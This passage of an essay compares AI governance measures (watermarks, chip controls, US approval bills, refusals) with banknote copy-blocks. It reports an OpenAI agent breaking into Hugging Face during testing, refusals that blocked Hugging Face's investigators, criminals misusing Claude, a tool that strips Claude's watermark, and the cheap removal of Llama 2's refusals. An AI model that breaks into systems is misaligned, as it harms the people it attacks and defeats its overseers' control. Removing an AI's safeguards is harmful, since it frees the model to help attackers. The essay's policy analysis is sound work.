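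A voluntary code sets out ways to comply, and the European Commission counted about 190 signatories by the end of July. A company that does not sign must show the authorities that its own methods are adequate. The code therefore works rather like an approved test procedure, and most companies will probably find it easier to sign.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), it covers images, video and audio, but not text, from services with more than a million monthly users. Companies must embed a hidden mark, let users add a visible one, and offer a free tool that detects their own system's output. The experts who chaired the EU's work on marking said the two sets of rules were aligned, in a statement published in the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*.

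*California Assembly Bill 853* requires large online platforms to check, from January 2027, whether content carries provenance data. China's rules have gone further since September 2025, requiring platforms to check files for hidden AI marks and show users a notice. The notice is close to the warning Dennett wanted, though the duty falls on platforms rather than phone makers. From 2028 California will also require makers of new cameras and recorders to give users the option of marking what they capture. This is closer to the banknote system than Dennett's plan is, because it marks genuine recordings. But only new devices will have to offer the option, so for years most unmarked photographs will still be genuine.

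Text is the hardest format to mark. A language model writes one word at a time and uses a random number to choose between words that would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company now marks the output of its AI system, Claude, by replacing the random number with a secret key combined with the few preceding words. Someone with the key can then check whether the words in a text match the choices the key would have produced. The method comes from Google DeepMind.

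The evidence is stronger when a passage has more points where the writer could choose between words. Suppose a passage has 100 points where either of two words would do. If Claude wrote the whole passage, all 100 would match the key, while about 50 would match by chance if a person wrote it. If Claude wrote 60% and a person wrote the rest, about 80 would match. Text written entirely by a person would reach 80 less than once in a billion times. With only 20 such points, the same mixture would give about 16 matches, which a person's text would reach about once in 170 times. A university that flagged every essay with at least 16 matches out of 20 would wrongly flag about 60 of 10,000 short essays by honest students. The real calculation is more complicated, but it is also less reliable for short texts.

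The mark is also weak where only one word is right, as in arithmetic or most computer code. To test whether the mark lowered quality, Google DeepMind added it to some of the answers that Gemini users received, and found no significant difference in their ratings. The key only affects the choice among words the model might have used anyway, so any loss of quality is probably small, though Todd Carpenter, who heads an American information standards body, doubted in The Scholarly Kitchen that a system could favour some words over others without any loss.

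The bigger problem for lawful users is that, as Anthropic acknowledges, the mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark throughout, so a researcher who writes a paper in Portuguese and has Claude translate it could look like someone who wrote none of it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that even proofreading can trigger detection, though Anthropic thinks light corrections will often be too few to register.

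The mark carries no information about the user, unlike the yellow dots on laser printouts. Carpenter warned that a company could still link a marked text to a customer if it kept suitable records, and that the authorities could demand those records. That is possible, but a company that stored all its answers could find the customer by searching for the text even without a mark, so storage is the greater danger to privacy.

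Anthropic concedes that people can remove the mark. Soon after the announcement, a developer released a tool that he says removes it and denied that his motive was fraud, according to CREATe, a British copyright research centre. Casual users can therefore download a tool made by one skilled person, as they could download unprotected music. Marks in images may be sturdier. In May 2026 OpenAI agreed to use Google's image mark, which was designed to survive ordinary changes such as resizing and compression, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*.

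Anthropic applies its text mark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. The European rule therefore affects users in countries that never adopted such a rule, though it has no effect on systems whose makers ignore it.

### Restricting chips

The computer chips used to train the largest AI models are easier to control than the models' output, because three companies, in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, dominate the production of advanced chips. A regulator could in principle require that these chips report how they are used, or stop working without permission.

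In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 such measures by how close they are to working. Some measures have versions at more than one level, so the table gives only examples.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, site inspections, export controls, reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | Identity checks on cloud customers, a register of chips, software that checks a chip's location |
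| Needs research | Counters inside chips, proof of how a developer trained a model, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Chips that refuse to join large clusters, training runs that need several governments' approval |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 3,000 kilometres and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

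A counter inside the chip would keep a running total of its calculations and stop the chip when an allowance ran out. One design spreads 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use 400 million transistors, only 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Nobody has built a working prototype.

Time is the greater obstacle. Ansari cites estimates that developing these counters would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take four more years before enough chips have them. If development had begun when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the counters would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Chips already sold would keep working without the counters, as old scanners kept working after the 1994 ban.

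Developers are also learning to do more with less computing. If the amount needed to reach a given ability fell to a third each year, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take about 2.4 × 10²³ after five and a half years. That is far below the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act adds extra duties. The most capable models would probably still need huge numbers of chips, so counting calculations might identify the newest dangers but miss older ones that had come to need less computing.

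A counter of calculations resembles the FCC's limits on radio noise, because it measures a quantity and no one has to judge a purpose. But radio noise is itself the harm, while a large number of calculations is only a rough sign of a dangerous model.

Ansari does not expect any chip to withstand tampering by a government that has it in a laboratory. The paper recommends designs that make tampering evident, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's seals and inspections do, instead of trying to make it impossible. That might be enough to deter companies, which have a lot to lose if inspectors catch them.

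### Approval before release

In 2023 OpenAI itself called for licences for the most powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. American politics then turned against regulation, and the federal government opposed state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The idea of requiring approval for models returned to Congress in 2026. That September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would also have overridden state laws.

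By early December Congress had three major proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A developer needs approval before it releases an advanced model |
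| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and officials can limit how fast capabilities grow |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but sets no binding safety standards |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to equipment authorisation. The FCC can refuse a computer whose measured radio noise exceeds a numerical limit in the rules, but an AI regulator would have no such limit. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), defined a catastrophic risk partly by its result. A model had to contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. That result is clearly defined, but a tester has to estimate beforehand how likely a model is to cause it.

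The timing of approval also matters. OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face during a test, before the company had released the prototype model involved, so approval before release would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act would also require tests earlier, before a company uses a model internally, but this break-in happened during testing. Most of the bill's measures would not start for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

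The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act tied approval to heavy spending on AI research so that smaller developers would be exempt, according to Rep. Obernolte's office. This spares small firms the fixed cost of testing, which is an advantage over the rules for small computer makers in the 1980s. But it also uses spending as a proxy for danger, and a cheaply trained model could still be harmful.

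Officials could also use approval for purposes other than safety. The radio licences that Congress created to prevent interference gave officials influence over programmes, and an agency that approves AI models could put pressure on developers over their models' answers about politics. An explicit list of permitted reasons for denying approval would reduce that risk.

### Refusals and openly released models

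The closest AI equivalent of a built-in block is a refusal. Developers train a model to turn down certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon, and often add separate programs that screen questions and answers. Like the banknote detector in Photoshop, these programs can stop a casual user who would not bother to look for another tool.

A company that runs its AI model on its own servers can see what each customer asks and close accounts, which copier makers could never do. AI offered this way is not a diffuse technology, because the company can monitor every user, but this monitoring also reduces users' privacy.

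That power has not kept determined users out. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. In November it reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few. Anthropic found and banned these users, but only after Claude had helped them. The extortion case is especially relevant to the comparison with banknotes because Claude let one person do work that would once have needed a team.

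Users can remove a model's refusals when its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, where no company sees the requests. In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 to remove nearly all the refusals from a version of Llama 2, a model that Meta had published. The developer cannot recall the copies. A regulator that approved the original model would have approved something users could change, as happened with software-controlled radios.

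California's law tries to reach these models through the websites that distribute them. It covers sites that let Californians download a model's code or weights, as The National Law Review explains, and from 2027 those sites may not knowingly offer systems that leave out the required marks. The rule should reduce casual use of unmarked models, but it will do less about copies that people already have or that foreign sites offer.

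Open models also help people whom refusals block by mistake. When Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate the July break-in at their company, the safeguards in the leading AI companies' models stopped them, according to The Scholarly Kitchen. They turned to an open-weight model without those restrictions. An investigator and an intruder may need the same technical answer, so a model cannot easily tell them apart from the question alone. This single incident does not show how often such refusals happen.

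### Where the banknote comparison holds

The banknote block had four advantages. Central banks could define the target by putting a mark on it, a few companies made most of the machines, society could tolerate the fakes that got through, and most people who tried to copy a note had little to gain by persisting. Few harms from AI share all four features.

| Harm | Clear target | Few makers | Tolerable remainder | Little to gain |
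|---|---|---|---|---|
| People innocently sharing AI pictures that others take for real | Yes, where the system marks them | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Students passing off AI text as their own | Partly, since translations carry the mark too | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Fraud by impersonation | In law, but not from the content alone | No | Partly | No |
| Breaking into computers | No, since defenders need the same help | Only for the most capable models | Partly | No |
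| Weapons that could kill many people | Partly | Only for the most capable models | No | No |
| AI systems acting against their developers' wishes | Not yet | Only for the most capable models | No | Does not apply |

The comparison works best for innocent sharing. Someone who forwards an AI picture without meaning to deceive has no reason to remove the mark, so a platform that reads the mark can warn the next viewer. Dennett hoped to contain roughly this nuisance, though he feared much worse. Nobody appears to have measured how much false belief comes from innocent sharing and how much from deliberate deception.

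Students are more like the owners of diesel pickups, because they gain something each time they defeat the restraint. A mark may still discourage many of them, since removing it takes effort and may not work. But in schools the mark is likely to catch careless students and those who used AI lawfully, and to miss many of the others.

Marks are poorly suited to preventing fraud. A swindler can use a system that doesn't add them, and the resulting message looks no different from a genuine one if most genuine messages are also unmarked. Confirming who sent a message would help more, much as a shop's note-reading machine checks for the features of real money. Schliesser noted that passwords, identity cards and two-step checks already do some of this.

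A block that stops most attempts can still let through serious damage when each success is very harmful. Suppose it stops 99% of 1,000 attempts. The ten that succeed would cost $200 if each were a fake $20 note, but $10 billion if each were an attack causing $1 billion in damage, the threshold in the July FRONTIER Act. The block may still be well worth having because it prevents most of the damage, but a government would also need other defences, such as better computer security and control of dangerous materials.

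Restraints on manufacturers are easiest to apply to chips and the largest AI models, because few companies make them. Regulating three chip manufacturers and a handful of AI companies is more like inspecting banknote printing plants than controlling every scanner. This advantage disappears once a model's weights are public and it can run on ordinary computers. Restraining manufacturers can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability and give defenders time, but it is unlikely to keep the ability scarce permanently.

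### Arguing from history

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue in *The Digital Gorilla* that the search for precedents is itself a mistake, which they call the "analogy trap". Lawmakers treat AI as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure, and each comparison brings its own rules, which overlap and conflict. For example, the EU's AI Act borrows from product safety law, so it focuses on when a system reaches the market and, in their view, neglects the power developers gain before then. They propose treating advanced AI as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and companies.

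The Hugging Face break-in gives this argument some support. Every restraint on copiers, radios and cars assumed that a person would be misusing the machine, because none of those machines could act on its own. But the replacement that Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose is also an analogy, which compares AI systems with institutions and borrows the separation of powers from constitutional law. They also accept that policymakers often reason successfully from established frameworks. Their objection is strongest against anyone who picks one comparison and adopts all its rules.

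The longest-running version of this dispute concerns nuclear weapons. Critics of that comparison note that a bomb is a specific weapon while AI has uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, and that private companies lead AI development. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history and concludes that many of them do not depend on the two technologies being alike. They use the comparison to describe rivalry between states more precisely, to find policies that would fail, or to make ambitious proposals seem thinkable. On this view, it is useful to learn why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

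Hatz's conclusion deserves somewhat less weight because the review included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI. It therefore left out scholars who had looked at the comparison and found nothing to recommend. The review is better evidence of how people use the analogy than of whether their advice was good.

The nuclear cases still show a problem that the domestic precedents do not. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled dangerous nuclear work. According to one of the studies Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study says the later non-proliferation treaty came about because both superpowers could by then destroy each other and wanted to stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. Remote off-switches in AI chips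 could draw the same objection the Soviet Union made, because most of the companies that design the best chips are American. Ansari expects many states to reject a switch that another government controls. People have suggested that several countries share control, but nobody has worked out in detail how that would operate.
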